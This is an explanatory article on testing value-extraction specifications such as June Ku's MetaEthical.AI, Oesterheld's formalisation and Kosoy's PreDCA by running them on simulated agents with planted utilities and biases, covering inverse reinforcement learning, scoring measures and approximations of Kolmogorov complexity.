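# Testing value-extraction specifications on simulated agents with known values

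## What does it mean to test a value-extraction specification on an agent with known values?

A value-extraction specification is a formal procedure that takes a description of a mind and returns a statement of what that mind values. Interest in such procedures comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because a system meant to serve somebody's values needs some account of them. One such proposal, June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, works from a description of a brain.

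A value-extraction procedure returns an answer for any mind, but when the mind is human, the answer is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a person truly values. Experimenters can instead try the procedure, or a simplified version of it, on a synthetic agent, which is a simulated decision-maker they wrote. They know the correct answer because they chose the agent's utilities (its planted values) and its errors. A recovery test consists of building such an agent, running the extraction on it, and comparing the result with the planted values.

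### Why humans supply no answer sheet

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why human subjects are of limited use for testing a program that predicts reward functions from behaviour. The test needs pairs, each made up of some behaviour and the reward function behind it. The experimenter can take the reward functions from subjects' own reports or infer them from their choices, but either way must assume something about how people err when they report or choose. If that assumption is wrong, the program can match every "true" reward in the data while everyone involved is still mistaken about what the subjects want. The data therefore already depends on a theory of human error, which is a large part of what the test was supposed to examine.

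Chan and colleagues also point out that, in practice, an experimenter cannot give a subject one bias and switch off the others. People show a mixture of biases, and psychologists have not yet discovered all of them.

A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately without identifying their values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking but miss the wish to quit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that it is easy to get a perfect fit by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A commuter who takes the bridge on 80% of days and the tunnel on 20% then gets a reward of −0.22 for the bridge and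 −1.61 for the tunnel. These rewards reproduce the commuter's behaviour exactly, whether the commuter likes the bridge or wrongly believes that the tunnel is slow.

Evans and colleagues used human judgement as another stand-in for the truth. They showed people the same observations that their program received and asked them to judge the agent's preferences, assuming that people are good at this in simple, familiar settings. This is a reasonable check on whether a program's conclusions look sensible to an ordinary observer, but it will not reveal a mistake that the program and the observers share.

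### The basic concepts

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For someone choosing lunch, it might give 4 to a noodle bar and 1 to a sandwich van. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, calls this a *reward function*. A *belief* is the probability the agent gives to some state of the world. Evans and colleagues consider, for example, a diner who sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. An observer who ignores this false belief will misinterpret the diner's walk.

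An agent's *planner* is whatever turns its utilities and beliefs into actions. Two visitors to a town may have the same tastes and the same beliefs about the town, yet one plans the evening backwards from the last train while the other heads for the nearest lit sign. They differ only in their planners. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) adopts a definition in which the planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality.

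A *bias* is a systematic failure of the planner to choose what best serves the agent's utilities. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, explains this behaviour better than a preference for losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them, which an observer might infer by taking the behaviour at face value.

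Most experiments in this area put the agent in a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of sequential decisions. It has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In a drive to work, for example, the junctions are the states, the turns are the actions, the ring road has some chance of leading into a jam, and each minute on the road slightly reduces the reward. A discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* determines what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. Part of a driver's policy might be to turn left at the church and go straight on at the bank.

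*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. It is useful for tasks such as cleaning a table, where nobody can write the reward down as they can for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing routes. The IRL problem as it stands has no unique solution because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

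IRL methods therefore need an assumption about the planner. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. Suppose the noodle bar is worth 2 and the van 1. With β at 0, the agent picks each half the time. With β at 1 it picks the noodle bar 73% of the time, and with β at 3 it does so 95% of the time. Unlike the graduate student's mistake, this agent's mistakes have no pattern except that they are rarer when they lose more reward.

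### The steps of a recovery test

Psychologists who fit mathematical models to choices have long run a more limited version of this test, called parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes the steps: simulating data with chosen parameter values, fitting the model to the simulated data, and comparing the fitted values with the chosen ones. A recovery test for an agent's values follows the same steps, and the quantities to recover include a utility function.

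The experimenter starts by writing the agent. In a Markov decision process an ideal planner can work from the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. It states that the value of being in s equals the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over chance. A computer solves it by applying the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle. Chan and colleagues plant biases by altering one piece of this equation at a time. Lowering the discount rate γ, or stopping after a few rounds, gives a short-sighted agent. Inflating the probabilities P of good outcomes gives an optimist, and passing the reward r through a curve that magnifies losses gives an agent averse to loss. Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives noise. Each alteration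 comes with a dial for its strength, so the experimenter can plant a slight bias or a severe one.

Next the experimenter produces the evidence. In IRL the evidence is behaviour, given either as trajectories (records of states and actions) or as the complete policy. The smallest worlds of Chan and colleagues had ten states and two actions, and the evidence in them was a trajectory of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Shah and colleagues used randomly generated 14-by-14 mazes and 8,000 demonstrations. A specification that takes the mechanism of a mind as its input instead needs the agent's internals, meaning its code, its memory, or whatever structure produces its choices.

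The extraction method must then run without access to the planted values. How much information it gets about the planner is a separate choice that changes what the test measures. The method may receive the true planner, assume an incorrect one, or have to infer the planner along with the values.

A toy case shows how much the result can depend on whether the extraction accounts for the agent's bias. Suppose the planted utilities are 4 for a noodle bar six blocks away and 1 for a sandwich van three blocks away in the other direction, and walking doesn't reduce utility. The planted bias is a horizon of five blocks, so the agent doesn't consider the noodle bar and walks to the van. From this one walk, the extraction must compare two candidates that are equally likely beforehand: the true utility function and its mirror image, with 1 for the noodle bar and 4 for the van. Suppose it ignores the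 horizon and assumes noisy rationality with β at 1. An agent with the true utilities would then choose the van about 5% of the time, and an agent with the mirror-image utilities about 95% of the time, so Bayes' rule wrongly puts 95% of the probability on the mirror image. If the extraction includes the five-block horizon, both candidates predict the same walk and the odds stay even. To learn more, the experimenter would have to start the agent on a corner within five blocks of both places.

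The last step is to compare the answer with what the experimenter planted, over many agents and a range of settings, because a favourable choice of agents can make a method look better than it is. In the worked example in *Ten simple rules*, a simulated gambler chooses between two slot machines a thousand times, and the fitting procedure recovers the noise parameter β well between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. A favourable setting may also explain why, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned rewards matched the planted ones almost perfectly in a road-network world and less closely in a firefighting one. The road-network rewards were linear in the features available to the learner, which makes them easy to recover.

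Researchers now also run such tests on language models. *IR³* (2026) starts with a known reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and treats it as the ground truth. It then reconstructs the reward from how training changed the language model's behaviour and compares the two.

### Three ways to score the answer

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows why the numerical distance between the planted utility function and the inferred one is a misleading score. Utilities of 4 and 1 are far from 400 and 100 but express the same preferences, while 0.04 and 0.01 are close to −0.04 and −0.01 but express opposite preferences. Experimenters mostly use other measures.

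*Log loss* applies when the method returns a probability for each candidate reward function. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true one, averaged over many simulated agents, and lower is better. Chan and colleagues used 64 candidates in their smallest worlds, so a method that learns nothing and gives each a probability of 1/64 scores ln 64, or 4.16. Giving the true candidate a probability of 0.5 lowers the score to 0.69. A method that gives it only 0.001 scores 6.9, which is worse than ignoring the evidence. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, count it as an advantage of logarithms when fitting choices that flatly wrong predictions weigh more than near misses. In the lunch example, the method that wrongly assumes noisy rationality scores 3.05, while giving each of the two candidates a probability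 of 0.5 would score 0.69.

The *percentage of attainable reward* measures how useful the inferred reward function is for planning. Shah and colleagues have an ideal planner act on the inferred function, then divide the reward it earns under the true function by the maximum possible. A planner given the mirror-image utilities goes to the van, earns 1 out of a possible 4, and scores 25%.

This score can be lenient. An inference of 4 for the noodle bar and 3.9 for the van would earn 100%, because the planner still goes to the right place even though the van's value is badly wrong. The error affects the score only when the surroundings change. If the noodle bar closes and a salad stall opens that is truly worth 2 (and correctly inferred to be), the planner goes to the van and scores 50%. Shah and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own mazes, where finding the single best square is enough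 for a nearly perfect result.

*Regret* is the value the best policy would have obtained minus the value the chosen policy obtained. For the trip to the van it is 4 − 1 = 3. Regret depends on the units, so multiplying all the utilities by ten turns 3 into 30, while the percentage stays at 25. Mindermann and Armstrong deal with this by confining rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies. In the lunch example, the worst policy is to eat nothing, which has a value of 0, so the result is 3/4 = 0.75. Regret is the natural measure for theorems because an upper limit on it limits the harm a wrong inference can do.

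Log loss is the more relevant score for a value-extraction specification, since the aim is to find out what the agent values and not only to act well in one maze. However, it requires a method that assigns probabilities to a list of candidate utility functions that includes the true one. A procedure that returns one utility function and no probabilities needs one of the other scores, preferably measured in many different environments.

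### Testing a specification and testing an algorithm

A low score can result from the specification or from the algorithm. The specification defines what counts as the agent's values, and the algorithm estimates those values from limited data with limited computing power. Suppose the specification says that an agent values whatever a noisily rational agent with the same behaviour would be pursuing. Under this rule, the smoker who wants to quit values cigarettes, and more data or a faster computer would only increase confidence in that answer. An algorithm can fail even when the specification is good, because it had data on too few choices or because its search stopped at a poor solution.

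In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano isolates the specification problem by assuming unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem far from solved. The table does not show which actions are mistakes, and a more accurate model of the person only reproduces the mistakes more faithfully. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly assume perfect knowledge of the policy, so observing more behaviour would add no information.

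Experimenters can separate the two causes by making one of them negligible. Chan and colleagues compute the probabilities exactly in their smallest worlds, so only the agent's bias and the assumption about it can explain a poor result there. Shah and colleagues tested a simulated agent that planned perfectly, using a method that correctly assumed it did. A neural network trained to imitate perfect planning led to 87.3% of the attainable reward, while a nearly exact calculation under the same assumption led to 98.1%, so approximation alone accounted for a loss of about eleven percentage points. In the lunch example the arithmetic was exact, so the assumption of noisy rationality caused the whole failure.

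When recovery fails in psychology, *Ten simple rules* advises suspecting a bug in the code (fairly likely, in its authors' experience) or an experiment with too little data. Both are problems with how the test was carried out. Nobody disputes what a learning rate is, because the model's equation defines it. There is no agreed equation for what an agent values, and a specification is an attempt to supply one. Ku's specification also relies on a quantity that no algorithm can compute in general, so any version that runs on a real machine has to approximate it. A wrong answer from that version could come from the definition or from the approximation.

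## What does Ku's specification compute, and how much of it has been run?

MetaEthical.AI is a goal function for an AI, written as computer code. It takes models of the world and of the human brains in it, and returns a ranking of outcomes for the AI to pursue. June Ku, a philosopher with long programming experience, introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which theorists use as a reference point although no computer can run it. Ku's code has a similar status because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and its adult brains.

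The code takes causal Markov models of the world and the brains as input and generates causal models, as Judea Pearl defines them, from these. A causal model consists of variables and rules that fix each variable's value from its direct causes, so it determines what would happen if something set a variable differently. The code can therefore examine how a brain would respond to every possible input, including ones the person never meets. Ku imagines an oracle supplying the brain's model, but thinks that a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of an individual brain, would probably also work. An experimenter who writes a synthetic agent already has such a model, because the agent's program fully specifies what causes what inside it.

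### Finding the decision algorithm in a brain

A causal model of a brain contains states and transitions but no beliefs or preferences, so the code has to attribute these to the brain. It does this by choosing a decision algorithm, which consists of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and choice rules. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku defines the brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies a list of criteria.

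A candidate qualifies only if it has an *implementation function*, which maps brain states to states of the decision algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must always give the same decision as translating the starting state and then letting the decision algorithm run.

A brain with two cells shows how this works. The first cell lights up when the noodle bar's sign is on, and a moment later the second cell copies the first. The agent walks to the noodle bar if the second cell is lit and to the sandwich van if it is dark. Suppose the map translates a lit first cell as the belief that the bar is open, and a lit second cell as the decision to go there. The decision algorithm has utilities of 4 for noodles, 1 for a sandwich and 0 for a locked door. With the sign on, the brain lights its second cell, which translates as a decision for the noodle bar. The algorithm starts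 from the belief that the bar is open, compares 4 with 1, and makes the same decision. With the sign off, the translated decision and the algorithm's decision are both for the van. If the map translated a lit second cell as a decision for the van, the two decisions would differ when the sign was on, and the map would fail.

Too many candidates remain even when the routes agree. The same two cells also fit an agent that assigns utilities of −4 to noodles, −1 to a sandwich and 0 to a locked door, and always picks the option with the lowest expected utility. This agent goes to the noodle bar whenever it is open, even though it likes noodles least.

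Ku excludes such readings by requiring instrumental rationality, which means choosing what best serves one's own utilities. The requirement covers both decisions about what to do, which first-order utilities concern, and decisions about what to value or how to decide, which higher-order utilities concern. A smoker who wishes to quit may have a first-order preference for a cigarette and a higher-order preference to lose that desire. An algorithm satisfies the requirement to the extent that the smoker's decisions about lighting up serve the preference for a cigarette and the smoker's decisions about what to want serve the preference to lose the desire.

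The algorithm should also be probabilistically coherent. An agent that is 70% sure the bar is open should be 30% sure it is closed. Its credences should also fit its causal models. If it thinks opening the bar switches on the sign, seeing the sign lit should make it more confident that the bar is open. Coherence and rationality together make up what philosophers call charity, the preference for interpretations that make sense of an agent.

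The algorithm should also compress the brain's transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next. Two cells leave little to compress. With ten lunch places, each open or closed, a full table of the brain's choices has 1,024 rows, but a ranking of the places and the rule "go to the best one that is open" reproduce the table in a few lines. A decision algorithm that merely lists behaviour therefore does badly on this criterion. The ideal measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, which is the uncomputable quantity in Ku's code.

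Finally, Ku wants the algorithm to be ambitious, meaning that it should explain as much of the brain as possible. Otherwise, an interpreter could attribute a small, coherent agent to a single reflex and leave the rest of the brain unexplained.

In a recovery test, the result could depend on how these criteria are weighted. The walker in the earlier lunch example prefers noodles but ignores anything more than five blocks away. An algorithm with no such horizon, but with a strong dislike of walks longer than five blocks, makes the same choices from every corner of the town. Because that algorithm is fully rational, the charity criterion favours it over the one with the horizon, which the experimenter planted. The planted algorithm can score higher overall only if it fits or compresses the walker's internal workings better, and by enough to outweigh its irrationality.

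### What a brain's thoughts refer to

The decision algorithm supplies only the syntax of a mind, meaning its internal expressions and how they combine. Ku's theory of what these expressions are about starts from sense data, which refer to their own occurrence. All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data.

Ku explains in later comments how a brain's thoughts can refer to the outside world. The simplest systems that have beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. A brain refers to something external when its workings make more sense if we interpret its thought as "the cause of these sensations" rather than "these sensations". Reasoning in accordance with the axioms of Pearl's causal models would be evidence for that interpretation.

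Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist and contrasts it with a causal theory of reference, on which a thought is about whatever outside thing has the right causal relation to it. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. Neo-descriptivists explain the difference by *intension*, roughly a function from possible worlds to the things a term applies to in each. Unlike reference, intension does not depend on what the outside world contains, so it can help to explain behaviour through processes inside the brain.

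This makes it hard to test the specification on very simple synthetic agents. The two-cell brain does no causal reasoning, so on Ku's theory it presumably has thoughts only about its own first cell, not about noodles. An experimenter who had given it a utility of 4 for noodles would get back a preference about sensory states, and could not tell from that alone whether the specification had failed or had correctly described a very limited mind. A fair test of values about the outside world needs an agent with an internal model of what causes its sensations.

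### From present preferences to considered ones

Ku's target is a brain's *rational utility function*, which may differ from the brain's current preferences. It is the utility function that the brain's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions about what to value or how to decide, while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. The brain's own higher-order utilities determine how good those decisions are. If the smoker's higher-order preferences favour losing the desire to smoke, the rational utility function should give that desire less weight or none.

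A reader of the Berkeley summary asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a rational value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that is not governed by satisfying one's higher-order decision criteria. Ku expects this definition to cover noise, biases and mere associations, though they are not part of it. A higher-order criterion that is outweighed by other criteria does not count as a distortion, and Ku compares it to a reason that is good on its face but gets overruled.

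The reader also objected that much of what makes a person unique lies in their distortions, so removing them should leave everyone with the same norm. Ku mostly doubts that any norm is shared by all agents, and expects human norms to overlap heavily but differ in subtle ways. Even two people with the same norm can end up with different values if the norm takes their current state into account. Ku takes no official position on what people's higher-order criteria are, but suspects they are some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

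These replies make the definition of distortion clear, but everything then depends on whether the code has identified the higher-order preferences correctly. The simulated agents of Chan and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues could not be used to test this, because they had rewards and biases but no preferences about what to value. An experimenter would have to give the agents higher-order preferences as well, and work out in advance what they should come to value as a result.

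Ku first tried to extract the higher-order criteria from the brain and apply them directly, then concluded that brains are too messy for that. The final specification simulates all possible continuations of the agent, meaning the ways in which it might develop, and combines their utility functions. Each continuation gets a weight that depends on

- the optimality of its prescriptions, or how well its values satisfy the agent's higher-order criteria;
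- agential identity, which is high when few unrelated influences have changed the agent's values, so that they still express this agent's dispositions and not a stranger's;
- its likelihood.

Suppose that the smoker has three possible continuations, and that the weight is simply the product of the three numbers. The figures are invented.

| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Share of total weight |
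|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and loses the desire to smoke | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Carries on as before | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Takes to a stronger brand after an advertising campaign | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4% |

The smoker will most probably carry on as before, but the continuation in which the smoker reflects has the most influence on the result. Making the identity score less sensitive would give the advertising campaign more influence on what the smoker "really" values. An experimenter could pass a recovery test on one agent by adjusting numbers like this sensitivity until the answer came out right, so they would need to fix the numbers beforehand and use them on many agents.

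Ku has criticised Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, an earlier proposal that extrapolates someone's values by simulating the whole person, because the simulation includes the person's biases along with their reasoning. The simulated person might become wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots or gradually develop values that no longer reflect the original person's. Ku's continuations face a similar danger because, as Ku acknowledges, the code has to simulate the brain in particular circumstances, which bring their own influences. Ku's specification guards against this with its weighting, which Christiano's proposal lacks in this form, but the weighting works only as well as the code can trace each change in value to its cause.

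### Combining the rankings

A *social welfare function* takes several sets of preferences and returns one. Ku uses this kind of function both to combine a single person's continuations and to combine the results for different people. Before comparing people, the code replaces each person's mental expressions with the things in the world they refer to, because one person's private concepts may not match another's. Ku describes the final step as choosing a centre of gravity between everyone's utility functions.

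Another reader found a flaw in the 2019 version. Its utility functions were ordinal, meaning that they ranked outcomes but didn't measure how much better one was than another. The combined ranking therefore could not settle a choice between the median outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. Suppose one diner values noodles, salad and a sandwich at 4, 3 and 1, and another values them at 4, 1.5 and 1. Both rank the dishes in the same order, and a coin toss between noodles and a sandwich is worth 2.5 to each of them. But the first diner should take the salad, and the second should toss the coin. Ku called this a "nice catch" and conceded that the utility functions would probably have to range over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

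Having only a ranking limits what a recovery test can measure. An ideal planner can use a ranking to choose between actions whose results are certain, but it may be unable to choose when an action could lead to any of several states. An experimenter could check whether the code put the planted outcomes in the right order, but could not in general compute regret or the percentage of attainable reward.

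The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on how finely the model of the world distinguishes outcomes. Suppose that three continuations of one person have these rankings and weights:

- noodles, sandwich, salad (0.40)
- sandwich, salad, noodles (0.35)
- salad, noodles, sandwich (0.25)

Here, the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The ranking with the smallest total weighted distance to all three is noodles, sandwich, salad, at 1.20, followed by sandwich, salad, noodles at 1.30. If the model treats salad with olives and salad without olives as separate outcomes, disagreements about salad count twice, even though no continuation cares about olives. The totals become 2.05 and 1.95, and the sandwich moves to the top. Ku answered that the initial version assumes that an oracle, or the AI's own model of the world, has supplied the right set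 of outcomes. In a toy world the experimenter would supply it, so a successful test would not address this problem.

### What Ku has executed

Ku wrote the specification in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, partly to have a compiler that checks for bugs and a console for trying out individual functions. The main function takes a model of the world and a set of brain models. One procedure associates each brain with a decision algorithm, and later procedures work out the rational values and combine them.

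One commenter expected some of these procedures to require computations that nobody knows how to do, such as mapping each brain to its rational self's values. Ku invited readers to name a specific function with this problem. The only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which could be replaced with a finite approximation. Ku said the rest should be computable, although its complexity "may be super-duper exponentially exponential".

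A brute-force search for the implementation function would check every way of mapping the brain's states to the decision algorithm's states. A brain with n on-off cells has 2ⁿ states, so even if the algorithm has only four states, there are 4 to the power 2ⁿ possible maps. That makes 256 maps for two cells, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for five, and a number with 617 digits for ten. A cleverer search could skip most of them, but the code also has to try different decision algorithms and then simulate every continuation of the agent.

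Ku has run parts of the code. When Ku reported on the project, about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, and Ku said these were generally the easier functions and simpler test cases. The tests found mostly minor bugs, and Ku expected more like them in the untested parts. Ku observed that code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an existing one. It might help considerably to have a testing framework that could replace procedures that need too much computation with stand-ins that return prepared answers.

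Tests of this kind compare a procedure's output with what its author intended, so they are useful for checking that the code calculates coherence as Ku defines it. Unlike a recovery test, they cannot show that the most coherent, compressed and ambitious reading of an agent contains the agent's actual values. That would require running the whole procedure, or at least the step that finds the decision algorithm, on an agent with planted values. Ku's posts and comments up to July 2026 report no such run, and web searches found none by anyone else.

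Ku describes the work as a scaffold in which a critic of one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory. The same structure would let an experimenter study components separately, for example by testing the choice of decision algorithm on a small agent without first settling how to weight continuations or combine people's values.

### What two other specifications would need

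Other authors have defined the values of a physical object or a program in ways that avoid parts of Ku's machinery. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works with cellular automata, worlds made of cells that change state by fixed rules. Any pattern on a finite set of cells may have preferences. The probability that a structure has utility function u comes from Bayes' theorem:

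P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

Here P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure. The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions.

A block of four on-off cells has 16 possible patterns. Suppose only one pattern keeps a certain lamp lit, while all 16 let disorder in the world increase. An agent that wanted the lamp lit would pick that pattern almost every time, while an agent that wanted disorder would pick it one time in 16. If the two goals have equal priors, observing this pattern makes the probability of the lamp goal about 94%. If the lamp goal takes four more bits to describe than the disorder goal, its prior is one sixteenth as large, and the two goals are about equally likely after the observation.

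Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "somebody who wanted to maximise u chose this structure". This is nearly true of a synthetic agent without biases, because the experimenter chose its program to pursue the planted utilities. It fits an agent with a planted bias less well, because the experimenter chose that agent's program partly because it pursues those utilities badly. Testing biased agents would therefore show whether the definition still works when their errors go beyond the approximate rationality it already allows.

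The formalisation is incomputable as it stands because it sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, and its suggested prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, is itself incomputable. Oesterheld adds that both probability distributions still need a more formal definition, and that P(structure | u) seems to require settling the disputed question of what rational choice is. Applying the theory to the real world would also require information about every particle. A toy version could avoid most of these problems. It would need a small automaton, a finite list of candidate utility functions with fixed priors, and an explicit rule for how a chooser picks structures.

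Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is a proposed protocol in which an AI finds the agents that could have prevented its creation, works out which of them is its user, and pursues that user's utility function. According to the overview *PreDCA*, the probability that a program has utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the program's policy),

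where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A program probably has a certain utility function if few random policies would serve it as well and if it is simple. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, that supports U by a factor of 1,024, and ten extra bits of complexity cancel the advantage. The penalty for complexity prevents the formula from attributing to a table the goal of being exactly the table that it is.

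The formula gives the wrong answer when applied to the lunch walker from a single corner. Suppose the possible policies are going to the noodle bar, going to the van and eating nothing. Two of the three do at least as well as the walker's trip to the van under the planted utilities, but only that trip does under the mirror-image utilities. If the two utility functions are equally complex, the formula gives the mirror image a probability of 67%. As before, correcting this would require walks from other corners.

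This part of PreDCA would be fairly easy to run on a small scale. Chan and colleagues' smallest worlds have ten states and two actions, and therefore only 1,024 deterministic policies, so a computer could score every policy under each candidate reward function. The experimenter would need to replace K(U) with a computable measure of complexity and decide how to draw random policies.

The complete protocol must also determine which programs the physical universe is running, and it uses a construction called the bridge transform to do so. Kosoy and Appel define the bridge transform for finite sets in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, and they call one of the definitions built on it tentative. Their framework also restricts what an agent can value. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst possible outcome, and additional copies of the agent must always be an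 improvement. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since humans can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. If an experimenter gave an agent values under which some worlds are worse than nothing, the framework in this form could not represent those values.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renames the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, describes it as hypothesised, and writes that most of the work on the wider research programme remains to be done. One unsolved problem in the programme is finding a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and lets a computer find good policies in a reasonable time.

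## How can an uncomputable specification be cut down to run on a small agent?

Ku expects any working version of the specification to be scaled down. In comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku writes that an eventual scaled-down AI would make its best guess with heuristics and approximations, but would still need an accurate concept of what they approximate. An experimenter who wants to run a recovery test has to make the reductions now, replacing Kolmogorov complexity with length in a small fixed language, the set of all decision algorithms with a finite list, the human brain with a few on-off cells, and the set of all continuations with a sample. Each replacement can change which values the specification extracts.

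### Description length in a small language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object depends on the programming language, which the definition does not specify. The invariance theorem makes the concept usable. For any two suitable ("optimal") languages, there is a constant c such that no object's complexity differs by more than c between them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. Roughly, c is the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. If c is 300 bits, the complexity of a text measured at three million bits changes by at most 0.01%, but an explanation of a toy agent that takes 40 bits in one language could take up to 340 in the other.

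No language is universally accepted as the natural one. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recount that Kolmogorov doubted anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily, though he expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin wanted the difference reduced to tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the PreDCA formula. John Tromp compressed a universal interpreter to 425 bits in a minimal language called combinatory logic. A difference of 425 bits in an exponent changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹²⁸. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that the difference between ordinary languages is more like 10,000 to 100,000 bits, judging by the Pascal interpreters of early home computers, which took up several kilobytes.

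Studying larger agents would not necessarily solve this. The invariance theorem limits the shift in each explanation's length to c bits when the language changes, so the order of two explanations is guaranteed to stay the same only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. A full description of a human brain would be enormous, but two descriptions that disagree only about whether one habit is a bias might differ in length by a few dozen bits, so a change of language could reverse their order.

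An experimenter could get almost any answer for short objects by choosing the language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that, for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. As a remedy, it suggests putting prior knowledge in front of the sequence, which makes the whole string long. In a recovery test, the experimenter could similarly describe many agents in one program. With a hundred agents, a 300-bit interpreter would add only three bits per agent.

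Further evidence will not always correct a bad choice of language. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), compression and prediction work with any universal machine, but there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, the ideal agent to which Ku compares the specification. AIXI doesn't explore enough to lose the bias of its starting assumptions, and the paper constructs two sets of assumptions under which it misbehaves drastically. Ku's procedure could also keep a bias, but for a different reason. If two decision algorithms fit every state of a brain equally well, no further observation of that brain will separate them, so any preference between them that comes from the language will remain.

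### How published approximations behave on short objects

Researchers often use ordinary file compressors to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that such methods cannot be used on strings of fewer than 100 symbols, and that the choice of compressor is crucial for short strings. A toy agent's complete table of choices may have only one or two dozen entries.

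The coding theorem method is an alternative for shorter strings. If m(s) is the probability that a randomly chosen program outputs the string s, then the complexity of s equals −log₂ m(s), give or take a constant. An experimenter can therefore estimate the complexity of s by running many small programs and counting how often they output it. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, did this with the 26.6 trillion Turing machines (simple idealised computers) that have five states and two symbols. They set aside the machines whose behaviour they could work out in advance and ran the rest for up to 500 steps each, which took 25 processors 18 days. The machines produced every string of up to 11 bits.

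The resulting order looks sensible in many places. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 ranked as the simplest. The order also had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the one from four-state machines, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The complexity values are harder to interpret. The string 1011 made up 0.33% of the output, which gives it a complexity of 8.3 bits, about twice its length. Soler-Toscano and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a string came from a random process rather than a small machine, assuming both are equally likely at first. The formula gives 97% for 10111011, even though that string is just 1011 repeated.

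Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, argues that the method's neglected constant probably outweighs its results. The proof of the coding theorem uses a complicated decoding machine, so the constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in these experiments are below about 20. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) had already conceded that the constant remains, but defended the method on the grounds that no other existed for short strings and that it tried to minimize arbitrary choices.

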